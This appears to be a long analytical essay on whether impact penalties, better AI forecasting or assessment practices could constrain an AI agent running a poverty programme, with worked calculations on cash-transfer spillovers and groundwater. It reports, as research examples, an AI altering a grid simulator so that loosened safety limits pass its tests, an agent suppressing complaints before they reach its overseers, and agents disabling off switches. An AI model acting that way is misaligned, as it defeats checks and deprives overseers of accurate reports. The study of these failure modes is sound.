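Accuracy statistics mostly measure errors from wrong models and from responses that someone had tried to predict. An auditor can grade only predictions that somebody made, so an effect that nobody looked for does not lower the score. Overridden warnings that proved correct, such as those from Scudder and Sri Lanka's scientists, do not lower it either and may raise it. The 79% accuracy in the British audit is therefore compatible with any number of harms that the environmental statements never mentioned. Similarly, every forecast about the poverty agent's payments could be correct, and the next valley's wells could still run dry because nobody had asked about them or because the foundation had ignored a warning.

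## Why do impact penalties break down on economy-wide effects?

An impact penalty should protect things nobody thought to ask about, such as the wells in the next valley. But researchers developed these penalties using examples such as vases and crates, where a change is usually damage, whereas many of the poverty agent's changes help some people and hurt others.

### The Kenyan programme as a penalty calculation

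Suppose the poverty agent drops its other plans and copies the cash programme in western Kenya. It spends its whole budget for the year on one-time payments of $1,000 to each of the 10,000 poorest households, and the region's other 30,000 households get no payment. If spending changes by as much as Egger and colleagues estimated, recipient households spend $339 more a year and non-recipient households $335 more, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

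A simple penalty in the style of AUP adds up how far each household's spending moves from where it would have been without the agent, and treats gains and losses alike:

deviation = sum over households of |spending with the agent − spending without it|

= 10,000 × $339 + 30,000 × $335 = $13.44 million

Gains to non-recipients make up $10.05 million of this, or three-quarters. If each of those households had lost $335 instead, the deviation would be the same.

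A loss of that size is plausible. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) describes an earlier Kenyan trial of cash payments. Three years later, recipients were spending $235 a month, neighbours who got nothing were spending $188, and households in villages without the programme were spending $217. The neighbours were therefore spending $29 a month less than households in the other villages, or $348 a year, which is about as much as non-recipients gained in the later study. These averages alone don't prove that the payments hurt the neighbours. But if the payments did cause the difference, a penalty on absolute change would rate the two programmes as almost equally bad for outsiders.

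### A threshold instead of a dial

A designer might expect a higher penalty strength, λ, to make the agent somewhat more careful. Let r be the reward for each household the agent pays and c the deviation that each payment causes. If the agent pays n households, its total is

n × r − λ × n × c = n × (r − λc)

When λ is below r/c, the bracket is positive and each additional household paid raises the total, so the agent pays all 10,000. When λ is above r/c, each payment lowers the total, so the agent pays nobody. When λ equals r/c, the agent is indifferent to how many households it pays.

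Suppose the foundation gives one point for each dollar that recipients gain, so r is 339. There are three non-recipients for each recipient, so c is 339 + 3 × 335 = 1,344, and the threshold is 339/1,344, or about 0.25. The table shows how the threshold depends on the effect on non-recipients, both for this penalty and for one that counts only losses, as relative reachability does.

| Effect on each non-recipient | c, counting any change | Agent pays everyone if λ is below | c, counting only losses | Agent pays everyone if λ is below |
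|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains $335 | 1,344 | 0.25 | 0 | no limit |
| No change | 339 | 1.00 | 0 | no limit |
| Loses $335 | 1,344 | 0.25 | 1,005 | 0.34 |

When the penalty counts any change, a programme that benefits the whole region is four times as easy to block as one that benefits only recipients. Counting only losses corrects that, but Turner and colleagues penalised gains to stop the agent from making itself harder to switch off. A designer could try to count only losses for households but any change in the agent's own power. Household effects and the agent's power are hard to separate here, because an agent that pays a quarter of the region's households gains influence over officials and traders by doing its job.

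The straight-line assumption is reasonable for the Kenyan data. Egger and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that effects grew in proportion to the amount of cash for any of their ten main outcomes. An explicit limit would also avoid the jump. If the foundation capped the total deviation at $5 million, the agent would pay about 3,700 households, a number that no λ reliably produces. But the cap would restrict gains as tightly as losses, and the agent would still need to know c to comply.

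That number is uncertain. The margin of error on the non-recipients' gain runs from about $90 to $580, which puts the threshold between 0.16 and 0.56. Park (2026), in *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment. Egger and colleagues had mostly counted only cash that went to villages within two kilometres, a distance they chose by how well it fitted the data. Park used the random assignment of the payments to test that choice and rejected it for spending, income and assets. With a radius of six kilometres, the estimated rise in spending is $320 for recipients and $225 for non-recipients, which raises the threshold to 0.32. An agent with λ set at 0.28 would pay nobody if it used the original estimate and everybody if it used Park's. Park's revised model of spending fails a further statistical test, so the $225 estimate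 may also need revising.

### Diminishing returns and the useful range of λ

The threshold softens when each further payment earns less reward than the one before. Suppose the foundation cares most about the poorest, so it gives two points for each dollar that the poorest household gains, and the rate falls steadily to zero for the 10,000th household. The agent then pays households in order of need until the reward for the next one no longer covers the penalty:

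339 × 2 × (1 − n/10,000) = λ × 1,344

It pays about 8,000 households when λ is 0.1, 5,000 when λ is 0.25 and 2,100 when λ is 0.4. Above roughly 0.5 it pays nobody. Adjusting λ has an effect again, but it changes only the size of the programme. Halving the number of payments halves the effect on outsiders, whether good or bad.

Some effects, however, don't shrink with the programme. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that the news of an AI acting could by itself change economic policy. Suppose the provincial government moves $4 million of clinic money to another district as soon as it hears about the foundation, however few families the agent pays. That adds $4 million to the deviation of every plan except doing nothing. If an operator starts with a high λ and lowers it slowly, the agent stays idle until λ reaches about 0.24, then goes straight to paying about 5,300 households, and no setting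 makes it start with 500. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the useful range of λ could be narrow or empty, and that problem arises here even with diminishing returns.

Turner and colleagues were more hopeful. When they reduced λ in the gridworld with the crate, side effects returned only at small values, so they suggested that a designer could lower λ until the agent became useful. A designer can repeat that experiment thousands of times in a gridworld, but in a region of 40,000 households each trial is a real programme, and some of the damage may not appear until the operator has moved on to the next setting. The same delay limits Overman and Bayati's method, since somebody has to observe the losses before the method can adjust λ.

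### When every action looks large

An economy is also sensitive to small disturbances. If the agent pays families on Tuesday instead of Friday, different people take the bus to market, some of them meet, and eventually different children are born. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started, the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan argued that any computer doing important work would have such effects, if only because its heat alters the weather. A detailed comparison of the world with and without the agent would therefore show a huge difference even if the agent had paid only one household.

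Lindner and colleagues explain why this leads to a choice between inaction and danger. Suppose ordinary disturbances give any action a deviation of 1,000, and poisoning a well adds 5. If the penalty weight λ is high, the agent does nothing. If λ is low enough for the agent to make a payment, it will hardly discourage the agent from poisoning the well, because that only raises the deviation from 1,000 to 1,005.

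They add that sensitivity matters less when only unusual actions set off large changes. A robot can avoid firing a weapon, but it has to move, just as the poverty agent has to spend money. A more accurate model of the world doesn't help with this problem, because an agent that can trace more consequences of a payment will count more of them.

### Delayed effects

The pumps cause the opposite error, because their main side effect takes years to appear. AUP compares taking an action with waiting one step, and Turner and colleagues show how badly this can understate a delayed effect. Suppose an agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns one point a step, and each point counts 0.4% less than the one before. Staying on forever is then worth 250 points. The agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off switch. If it waits one step, it can still disable the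 switch on the next, so it can still attain 249 points. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, even though the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250.

The same arithmetic applies to groundwater. Each day of pumping looks almost harmless because the agent could still turn off the pumps tomorrow, but twenty years of pumping empties the wells.

Simulating further ahead helps, but the agent does nothing in the simulation after its first action. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent simulated this way can't plan its landing after a jump. For the poverty agent, the simulation would show one month of payments and then nothing, so no trader would buy a truck and no family would come to rely on the money. It would also show the pumps running with nobody to limit their hours. The agent would probably underestimate the effects of its payments and overestimate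 those of its pumps. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent intends to do next, which here means forecasting the whole programme.

### When people depend on the agent

Doing nothing is unsafe for an agent driving a car, and Lindner and colleagues point out that going back to an earlier baseline doesn't help if the agent took over while the car was moving. The poverty agent could be in the same position if it took over an existing programme from the province, because doing nothing would cut off families on the first day.

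The agent can also create the dependence. After three years of $30 monthly payments, some families have borrowed against them and the province has closed a clinic it thought the region no longer needed. If the agent stops, 10,000 families together lose $300,000 a month. A stepwise baseline gives stopping a penalty of zero, because stopping is the inaction it uses for comparison. A baseline in which the agent never acted is no better, because ending the payments brings the families' spending closer to that baseline and reduces the penalty.

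Filan describes a related failure in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*. A system has built most of a nuclear power plant that will soon start up, but it has not yet added the safety features that would prevent a radiation leak. With a stepwise baseline, the leak is already part of the expected future, so preventing it counts as a deviation and is penalized. If the poverty agent had installed its pumps before learning about the wells, adding a shut-off valve would be penalized for the same reason.

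The foundation could choose a different baseline, such as "keep paying current recipients and phase the money out over two years". Lindner and colleagues consider this possible where experts know a safe default policy, but time-consuming and not always feasible. Somebody has to work out how fast families can adjust, which would take an ex ante assessment.

### Less change and more harm

In the chemical plant example from the review by Lindner and colleagues, a penalty on the mass of waste favours a little poison over a lot of oxygen. The same problem can arise in the poverty agent's region. Suppose the agent has two plans that help recipients equally. Cash raises the spending of 30,000 other households by $335 each, a deviation of $10.05 million. Pumps don't affect most outsiders, but they dry up the wells of 500 families in the next valley, who each lose $2,000 a year buying water, a deviation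 of $1 million.

Both plans earn the same reward, so the agent prefers the pumps for every λ above zero. Raising λ only strengthens that preference until the agent does nothing. A penalty that counted only losses would get this case right, provided it covered the next valley and the agent expected the wells to fail.

### Many agents that each do little

Ten foundations might each send an agent to pump water from the same aquifer. Each agent lowers the water by 10 centimetres a year, rain raises it by 45, and the wells run dry once it has fallen two metres. With all ten agents pumping, the water falls by a net 55 centimetres a year, so the wells run dry in less than four years. With only nine, they would still run dry in about four and a half. Under a penalty that counts families who lose their water, each agent is therefore responsible only for bringing the loss forward by less than a year,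 although the ten together cause all of it.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognised that many low-impact AI systems could have a large combined impact. Their remedy is to make each system indifferent to whether the others exist. This may stop the systems from working together on something that none could do alone, but it doesn't prevent the loss of the wells. An agent that reasons as though the other nine were switched off finds that rain more than replaces what it pumps, so its penalty for lost wells is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein call the remedy a patch and don't prove that there are no further problems.

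A penalty on the water level would at least count each agent's 10 centimetres. But a λ low enough to allow one scheme would allow all ten. To prevent the loss, somebody would have to forecast the total and divide the available water among the agents, and no agent's own reward function does that.

### Comparing probabilities

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects it to be hard to design an impact measure that is independent of human values, prevents every catastrophe and still leaves the AI useful. Researchers have proposed several fixes, but most make the measure depend more on human values.

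One repair, from Armstrong and Levinstein, deals with sensitivity by comparing probabilities instead of exact histories. The chance meetings on the bus then largely cancel out, because nobody can predict how they will turn out. Lindner and colleagues considered this approach promising but knew of no impact penalty that used it when they wrote their review.

A rise in the price of maize is predictable, however, so it doesn't cancel out, and neither do most of the systemic side effects that an assessor could hope to catch. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, the largest gap between two probabilities, also ignores the size of a change. If maize would certainly cost 40 cents without the agent, the gap is 1 whether the payments are certain to raise the price to 41 cents or to 80 cents. A different measure of distance could fix that.

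Ignoring unpredictable effects also creates problems. Filan doubts that an AI should be free to tip many close elections just because each could have gone either way. Krakovna warns in the discussion that an agent might deliberately cause unpredictable effects if it isn't penalized for them.

The agent also needs both sets of probabilities before it acts, and producing them requires an economic forecast. The regional model discussed earlier predicted an income gain almost four times as large when it assumed idle workers as when it didn't, so the agent's penalty would depend on which assumption the agent made.

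### Choosing coarser variables

Another way to remove noise is to measure fewer things, such as average income and the number of children in school. But averages can also hide the harm. For example, the agent's original plan moves $40,000 a month from maize buyers to sellers, which barely changes the region's average income.

Filan's test cases include a similar problem, in which a system that cools a data centre can't avoid changing where hurricanes go, even if their total number stays the same. If the penalty uses a variable that only counts hurricanes, it treats storms over empty land the same as storms aimed at industrial countries, but if the variable tracks each storm, every action looks drastic. The designer needs a variable with an intermediate level of detail, and has to know that people care about cities to find it.

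Krakovna gives the example of poisonous gas, which a person in the room may be unable to perceive. An agent limited to what people notice would miss it too. The planners in Bangladesh had chosen a coarse variable, germs in the water, which left out arsenic. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues more generally that existing impact measures require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which is impossible when the environment is complex and open-ended.

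Filan has the impression, though not a firm belief, that choosing the right variables would take about as much human input as teaching an AI what people value. If so, a designer could teach the values instead and would not need the penalty.

### Weighting effects by value

A designer could instead give good changes a positive weight and bad ones a negative weight. At one point per dollar gained or lost, the Kenyan programme scores 13.44 million points if outsiders gain. If they lose $335 each, it scores 3.39 million − 10.05 million = −6.66 million points. The agent would make the payments in the first case and withhold them in the second, a clear improvement on a penalty that is the same in both.

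But this is the benefit side of a cost-benefit analysis, and it needs the same inputs. The agent must forecast whether outsiders will gain, which theory alone doesn't settle. Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, explain that transfers can spread through gifts and loans but can also crowd local services and raise prices in thin markets. In their simulated example, the losses outweigh the direct gains.

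Someone must also choose how much weight an impact penalty gives to each side effect. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) reports a Rwandan trial in which large cash transfers seemed to reduce the savings of ineligible neighbours while raising vaccination rates. The test had little statistical power and showed no consistent pattern, but if both effects were real, an agent would need to know how to weigh lost savings against additional vaccinations.

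Krakovna has a good answer to part of this objection. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna called avoiding side effects a minimal form of value alignment. A rough rule about low impact may be easier to express than everything people want, and it could still prevent catastrophes. In the discussion Turner started, Krakovna adds that an impact measure can depend on human values, as long as it is easier to build than a complete account of them. One option is auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about. Another is a method from Shah and colleagues that infers preferences from the state of the world before the AI acts. For example, an unbroken vase in the middle of a room suggests people have been walking around it.

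That inference is much weaker in a poor region. Families may live without clean water or a clinic because they can't afford them, so the starting state reflects what people could not change as well as what they wanted to keep. A broad sample of goals, such as food prices, wages, well levels and infant deaths, would serve the poverty agent better. But it would closely resemble the list of effects that assessors draw up before a programme begins, and could leave out arsenic just as easily.

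### Exempting the intended effect

Armstrong and Levinstein would exempt the desired effect from the penalty, because people usually know what good they want from an AI much better than they know what harm to forbid. In the Kenyan calculation, exempting the recipients' gains lowers c from 1,344 to 1,005 and raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.34, but the penalty still applies to every dollar that outsiders gain.

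The foundation could instead exempt the payments from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein describe such an exemption for an AI that sends a message. The penalty compares worlds in which the same message goes out, whether the AI or a random process wrote it, so it covers everything the AI does except the message. They warn that the message can still be dangerous. If the message is a list of payments, both worlds contain the payments and the resulting rise in the price of maize, so the agent is not penalized for that rise. The penalty would still usefully discourage the agent from bribing a clerk or taking over a bank, but it would not count the systemic side effects of the payments.

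Armstrong and Levinstein's arrangement for deflecting an asteroid, in which two AI systems each supply one coordinate, has the same result. In a payment programme, one agent could choose the households and another the amounts. Neither choice moves any money without the other, so neither agent incurs a penalty for the payments or their effects. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the arrangement fails if the agents can see each other at work, because each must act as if the other is off. Two agents that ran a programme for years would soon notice that families were getting paid, which would reveal to each that the other was on.

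A subtler version exempts a particular result from the penalty. In one of the paper's examples, an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and without the AI a random process would choose. The penalty compares only worlds in which the chosen stock beats all the others. The random process has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing that stock, so the comparison world is unusual but not bizarre. For the poverty agent, the result might be that poverty in the region halves within three years. The agent would then incur no penalty for changes that normally accompany that fall, such as higher wages and busier markets, but would still incur one for stranger changes.

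This comes closest to what the foundation wants, but nobody can draw a region's economic outcome at random from a list of 1,000. To calculate the penalty, the agent would have to predict how poverty might have halved without its involvement, perhaps through a new road or good harvests, and what else would have changed in the process. If regions like this one usually grow richer by pumping more groundwater, the comparison world has dry wells too, and the agent incurs no penalty for draining them.

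## Would an AI that predicts better need no such constraint?

Most of these failures arise because an impact penalty penalizes change, which is only a proxy for harm. An agent that could predict harm directly would have little use for the proxy. It would predict that its payments would raise the price of maize, count the landless family's $2 as a cost, and order grain before the lean months. It would account for the next valley's wells and so cancel or move the pumps. It would go ahead where outsiders stood to gain, as they did in western Kenya, although a penalty on change might have stopped it.

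The argument that better prediction makes the constraint unnecessary is good if the agent can predict effects far from its target and gives them the weight that the affected people would want. AI systems are improving quickly at prediction, at least on questions that researchers can score.

### Forecasting events and trial results

AI has nearly caught up with professional forecasters on questions about events. The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular contest between professionals and AI systems, or bots, on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

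The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026, comparing AI with people who have unusually good forecasting records. Good Judgment, which provides human forecasts to clients, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. That objection does not apply to the Metaculus contest, where both sides answer the same new questions. But such contests can only rank forecasters against each other, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out. A bot could match the best professionals at forecasting the price of maize in a remote district because neither can forecast it well.

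The foundation also needs to know what its payments would do, and a better test of whether AI can help with that is whether it can predict the results of trials. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked language models to predict the results of economics studies, almost all of them randomised, from their registered plans. The models had no web access, and the results came out after the models' training data ended. The table gives errors in standard deviations for the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 862 questions from 21 papers. An error of 0.05 is roughly the difference between the 50th and the 52nd percentile.

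| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
| Average of similar development studies (older sample) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

The last row uses the data from which Vivalt earlier concluded that one study predicts the next one poorly. It covers different programmes, so the comparison is loose. Small errors are also easier when most effects are small, and a forecaster who always predicted no effect would have had a mean squared error of only 0.040. Astra's error was still half that. For five of the six models tested, including Astra, ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained between 75 and 83%. Vivalt warns that studies with detailed plans may be the easiest to forecast.

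Ordinary trials miss spillovers such as the landless family's loss, so an AI system that learned to predict trial results would learn to leave them out too.

Older models did much worse when they had to imitate the participants one by one. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and four open models to simulate two COVID-19 vaccination trials, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for testing. After training on related studies, the four open models predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

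Training on a fifth of each trial's data brought the predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones, but the predicted effects followed whatever effects happened to appear in that small sample. In Ghana, the sample contained only ten or eleven villages per group. The larger cash payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points in that sample, but raised it by 11.2 points in the villages held back for testing. As far as the data could show, the trained models predicted effects no better than a forecast of no effect. Newer models may well do better, but a simulated onion market could still reproduce last year's harvest closely and be wrong about how farmers would respond to advice.

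### Forecasting is different from intervening

Suppose a shop cuts the price of tissues whenever it expects a bad week for flu, and keeps no record of why. A model trained on its sales will learn that low prices go with high sales, and will forecast well as long as the shop keeps setting prices this way. But if the owner cuts the price in a week with little flu, sales will fall short of the forecast, because flu caused part of the increase that the model associates with low prices.

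Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, derive the size of this error for a simple case, with sales, prices and demand measured in logarithms:

learned effect = true effect − δ × (variance of hidden demand / variance of price)

Here δ is how strongly the shop lowers its price when it expects high demand. Suppose a 1% price rise really cuts sales by 2%, δ is 0.5, and hidden demand varies twice as much as price. The model then learns an effect of −2 − 0.5 × 2 = −3, which overstates the response by half. More data from the same shop makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

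On real sales of snack crackers, the model with the most accurate forecasts was off by 37% on average. It predicted that sales would fall after a 10% price rise in only 83% of cases. An econometric method designed to isolate the effect of price had a forecast error of 46% but got the direction right every time. Hong and colleagues also tested the models in a simulated market where they knew the true effects. When prices responded to hidden demand, more data generally improved the forecasts but not the predicted effects of a price change.

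The poverty agent could make the same mistake with grain. Relief agencies send grain where harvests have failed, so past records link deliveries to high prices, and an agent that learned only from those records might predict that its deliveries would raise maize prices. A language model trained on text about famine relief would probably avoid this mistake. The models that Hong and colleagues tested worked on tables and time series and had no such background information.

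*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tests language models more directly, using simulated worlds that researchers can rerun a thousand times with and without an intervention. In a simulated epidemic, the models forecast infections after a vaccination campaign. All 23 models in the main comparison did better than a forecast that ignored the campaign, and more capable models generally did best. But when there was no campaign, only 7 of 24 models did better than a standard set of epidemic equations.

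In a strategy game, Lee and colleagues gave the models one true fact about what would happen next. Where the fact mattered, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten, but by the wrong amount, so accuracy did not improve on average. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these results probably understate what they can do. An agent that can predict that food prices will rise, but not whether they will rise by 1% or 10%, can't tell whether the landless family will lose 20 cents a month or $2.

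### Hayek and the knowledge that nobody has collected

Good predictions also need data. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 language models predict the economic behaviour of American households, including how they adjust to policy changes. A conventional statistical method came first on most tasks, with the leading language models close behind. The tests drew on six large household surveys, and a poor rural region may have no such surveys.

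Friedrich Hayek thought that no survey could fill such a gap. In his 1945 article "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he argued against central planning on the grounds that nobody has the facts a planner would need. If one mind knew everybody's wants, skills and resources, it could calculate the best use of them. But this knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns "particular circumstances of time and place". One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics lose this kind of knowledge because officials have to lump together things that differ in location or quality.

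Prices let people act on knowledge that only others have. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and its users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. In the agent's region, a trader who knows which bridge floods in March brings in grain early, and families benefit without hearing about the bridge.

In a 1968 lecture, "Competition as a Discovery Procedure", Hayek added that markets create some of this knowledge. Nobody knows whether a second truck would be profitable on the bad road until a trader tries it, so the agent can't collect that fact in advance.

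Oskar Lange, an economist who had defended socialist planning in the 1930s, replied in the 1960s that a computer could solve a planner's equations in less than a second. He regarded the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. His reply addresses the calculation, but Hayek's main point was about the facts that go into it. A better modern reply is that phone payments, satellite images and tax files now record many of those facts.

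In *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used the income-tax records of all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what people on job-training programmes would have earned without the training. Their estimates of the programmes' effects closely matched those from 37 randomised trials, with errors about as large as the trials' own. Economists' earlier statistical methods, applied to small surveys, were often far off.

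Yet Chetty and colleagues also found that the same programme had very different effects in different places and years. Their method works back from earnings that people have already received, so it cannot show how a trader would respond to an offer that nobody has made. Most smallholders in the agent's region file no tax return. People may also change the things being measured once money depends on them. If the agent used thatched roofs to identify poor families, as GiveDirectly did in Kenya, a family might put off buying a metal one. The traders can use AI too, which would let them change their plans faster and make those plans harder to forecast.

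More data and computing therefore weaken Hayek's argument most where records are good and the future resembles the past. The argument favours cash over a grain mill, because each family can spend cash according to what it knows. It does not justify leaving everything to the market. Nobody in the region pays for groundwater, so people don't see a rising price when it is running out, and a family that can't afford eggs has no influence on how many hens its neighbours keep.

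### Forecasts that change what they predict

Merton's point that publishing a forecast can change the outcome is a separate difficulty from missing data, because it affects even a forecaster who knows how people will react. Suppose farmers plant more onions when the agent forecasts a higher price, and a forecast of f cents a kilogram leads to this price at harvest:

actual price = 60 − 0.5 × f

If a crop's price is forecast at 20 cents, farmers plant less and the price reaches 50. If the forecast is 50, they plant more and the price is only 35. The only forecast that comes true is 40. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome.

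An agent that doesn't know the formula could try to learn the right forecast by repeating last season's price. Starting from 20, its next forecasts would be 50, 35 and 42.5, getting closer to 40 each season. If farmers reacted three times as strongly (actual price = 100 − 1.5 × f), the right forecast would still be 40, but after a forecast of 44 the prices would be 34, 49 and 26.5, with larger errors every season. Machine-learning researchers call this problem performative prediction. Juan Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated retraining settles if people respond weakly enough to the predictions, but may not otherwise. An agent's forecasts affect the price more when it advises 5,000 farmers than when it advises five.

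Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if the agent published it. If it predicts a busy market day, traders come and the market is busy, but if it predicts an empty one, they stay at home. Either forecast would be accurate, although families would much rather have the busy market. An agent rewarded only for accuracy might even favour the empty one, since zero sales are easier to predict exactly. The agent therefore chooses an outcome when it publishes a forecast, and how well it chooses depends on its goals.

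### Better knowledge and a slightly wrong goal

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that skill at prediction makes a slightly wrong goal more dangerous. In their model, a designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to write out in full, so the designer gives the agent a proxy, an approximate score for each outcome that is fixed in advance. The agent knows exactly how likely each plan is to lead to each outcome and picks the plan with the highest expected score.

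One of their examples is an AI system that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the system loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A less capable system would not have found this solution. The designer could forbid this trick once someone had thought of it, but could not list every such trick beforehand.

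Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks, each the best expected result under a different kind of ignorance. The first, the *contemporary value*, is for a robot that knows neither its surroundings nor anybody's wishes. That robot will fall over and do little harm, so this value roughly corresponds to how things are before anyone deploys an AI. The second, the *primordial value*, is for a robot that knows its surroundings perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to anyone's wishes. That robot could rearrange the world, and in the situations they consider, this value is far lower. They count performance as catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

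Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that the proxy must contain for the agent to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1 / a) × D

D = v × log₂(v / u) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v) / (1 − u))

Here v is the threshold and u is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has some chance of being one that a capable agent could bring about, and a is the highest of these chances. The designer does not know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to cover a long list of acceptable alternatives. The length of that list is roughly 1/a.

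If v is 0.5 and u is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about preferences, but not obviously impossible for a system trained on much of the internet. Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger numbers, with terabytes perhaps needed to describe one acceptable outcome and a list that might have millions or billions of entries. Nobody has measured how rare acceptable outcomes are, so the theorem alone can't establish that a safe proxy is out of reach.

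The theorem also assumes that learning how people value one outcome does not help predict how they value another. Real preferences are more regular, since someone who minds a dry well in one valley will mind it in the next. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement may stay just as large, because if the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible, reaching at least one of them is no easier than reaching a particular one. This seems too pessimistic for broad groups. "The wells still have water" is true in countless possible histories, and an agent could almost always bring about one of them, even if it could rarely bring about any particular one.

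Another important assumption is that the proxy is fixed in advance, so nothing the agent learns about the world can improve its understanding of what people want. This excludes the optimistic case. An agent that predicts people well might also predict what they would object to. Marklund and colleagues accept that an agent could do better by asking questions and updating its goal as it works, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. They also note that today's systems usually stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly maximise a score afterwards. But an agent can predict objections without caring about them. If its reward is the measured income of enrolled households, it could use an accurate forecast of complaints to stop those complaints from reaching the foundation.

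Another result from Marklund and colleagues suggests that a limited agent can be useful. The designer limits the agent by deducting more reward the further its choice of plans departs from a harmless default. They prove that, however little information the proxy may contain, there is a proxy and a penalty strength that give a better expected result than the contemporary value, provided the default plans differ somewhat in how well they turn out. They call this Goldilocks' Law because a fully capable agent causes catastrophe, a completely restricted one adds nothing, and one in between can do some good.

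The deduction resembles an impact penalty, but it measures departure from default behaviour rather than from a default state of the world, so the designer could calculate it without forecasting effects such as the price of maize. However, the theorem proves only that a suitable limit exists. The operator would have to search for the right setting, as with λ, and the benefit might be tiny. The theorems also do not prove that harm rises steadily as an agent learns more, so an operator could not count on a gradual warning.

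### Who may lose

An agent that forecasts well could do without an impact penalty, which applies the same caution everywhere. It could act quickly where its predicted range for an effect is narrow and run a pilot where the range is wide. In Vivalt's data, wider ranges tended to go with larger errors. But the agent produces a range only for effects that it or someone else has thought to ask about, which in Bangladesh would have left out arsenic.

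Even if an AI predicted every effect perfectly, the foundation would still have to choose between plans. Suppose a plan with pumps raises the incomes of 10,000 households by $300 a year, but 500 families in the next valley each have to spend $2,000 a year on water. A plan without pumps raises the same 10,000 incomes by $180 a year and harms nobody. The net gain is $2 million a year with pumps and $1.8 million without. Two people who accept these forecasts could still disagree, because someone who adds up the money would choose the pumps and someone who gives priority to avoiding serious losses would not.

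Accurate prediction would make compensation easier, because the agent would know which families stand to lose. It could take $100 from each recipient's gain and pay each of the 500 families $2,000. Recipients would still be $200 better off, which is more than they would gain without the pumps, and by this calculation nobody would lose. But $2,000 only covers the cost of the replacement water. A family might value its own well more than that, or might not want its water to depend on whether the agent keeps paying. The agent might be right almost every time about which families would accept the money. But if it acted on its predictions without asking, families who would have refused would still lose their wells, and those who would have agreed would lose the chance to bargain for more.

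## Which assessment practices could constrain an AI with a broad goal?

Governments and development agencies can't rely on perfect forecasts either, but some of their practices, such as delaying irreversible decisions, help even when a forecast is wrong.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose the foundation could pay for irrigation pumps in one village. The pumps would bring in $10,000 in the first year. If rain refills the aquifer, they would bring in another $30,000 later. If it doesn't, people in the next valley would lose $30,000 more than the farmers gain. The two outcomes are equally likely, and nobody can avoid the bad one once the pumps are installed. A hydrologist could find out within a year whether the aquifer refills.

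| | Aquifer refills | Aquifer doesn't refill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install now | $40,000 | −$20,000 | $10,000 |
| Wait a year, install only if it refills | $30,000 | $0 | $15,000 |

Waiting is worth $5,000 more than installing the pumps now, even though it gives up the first year's income. But an ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares installing now only with never installing, and the pumps pass because they gain $10,000 on average.

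Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1974, as did Claude Henry, that such analyses leave out the value of learning before an irreversible step, called the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing when the decision-maker expects to learn something, minus the value of postponing without learning. Without the hydrologist, the later gains and losses average zero, so postponing would be worth nothing and the quasi-option value is the full $15,000. That exceeds the $10,000 from acting now, so the foundation should wait.

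The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead subtracts the best result available without waiting, which gives $5,000. Waiting is better under both definitions, but an agent that compared this $5,000 with the $10,000 would count the value of acting now twice and install the pumps.

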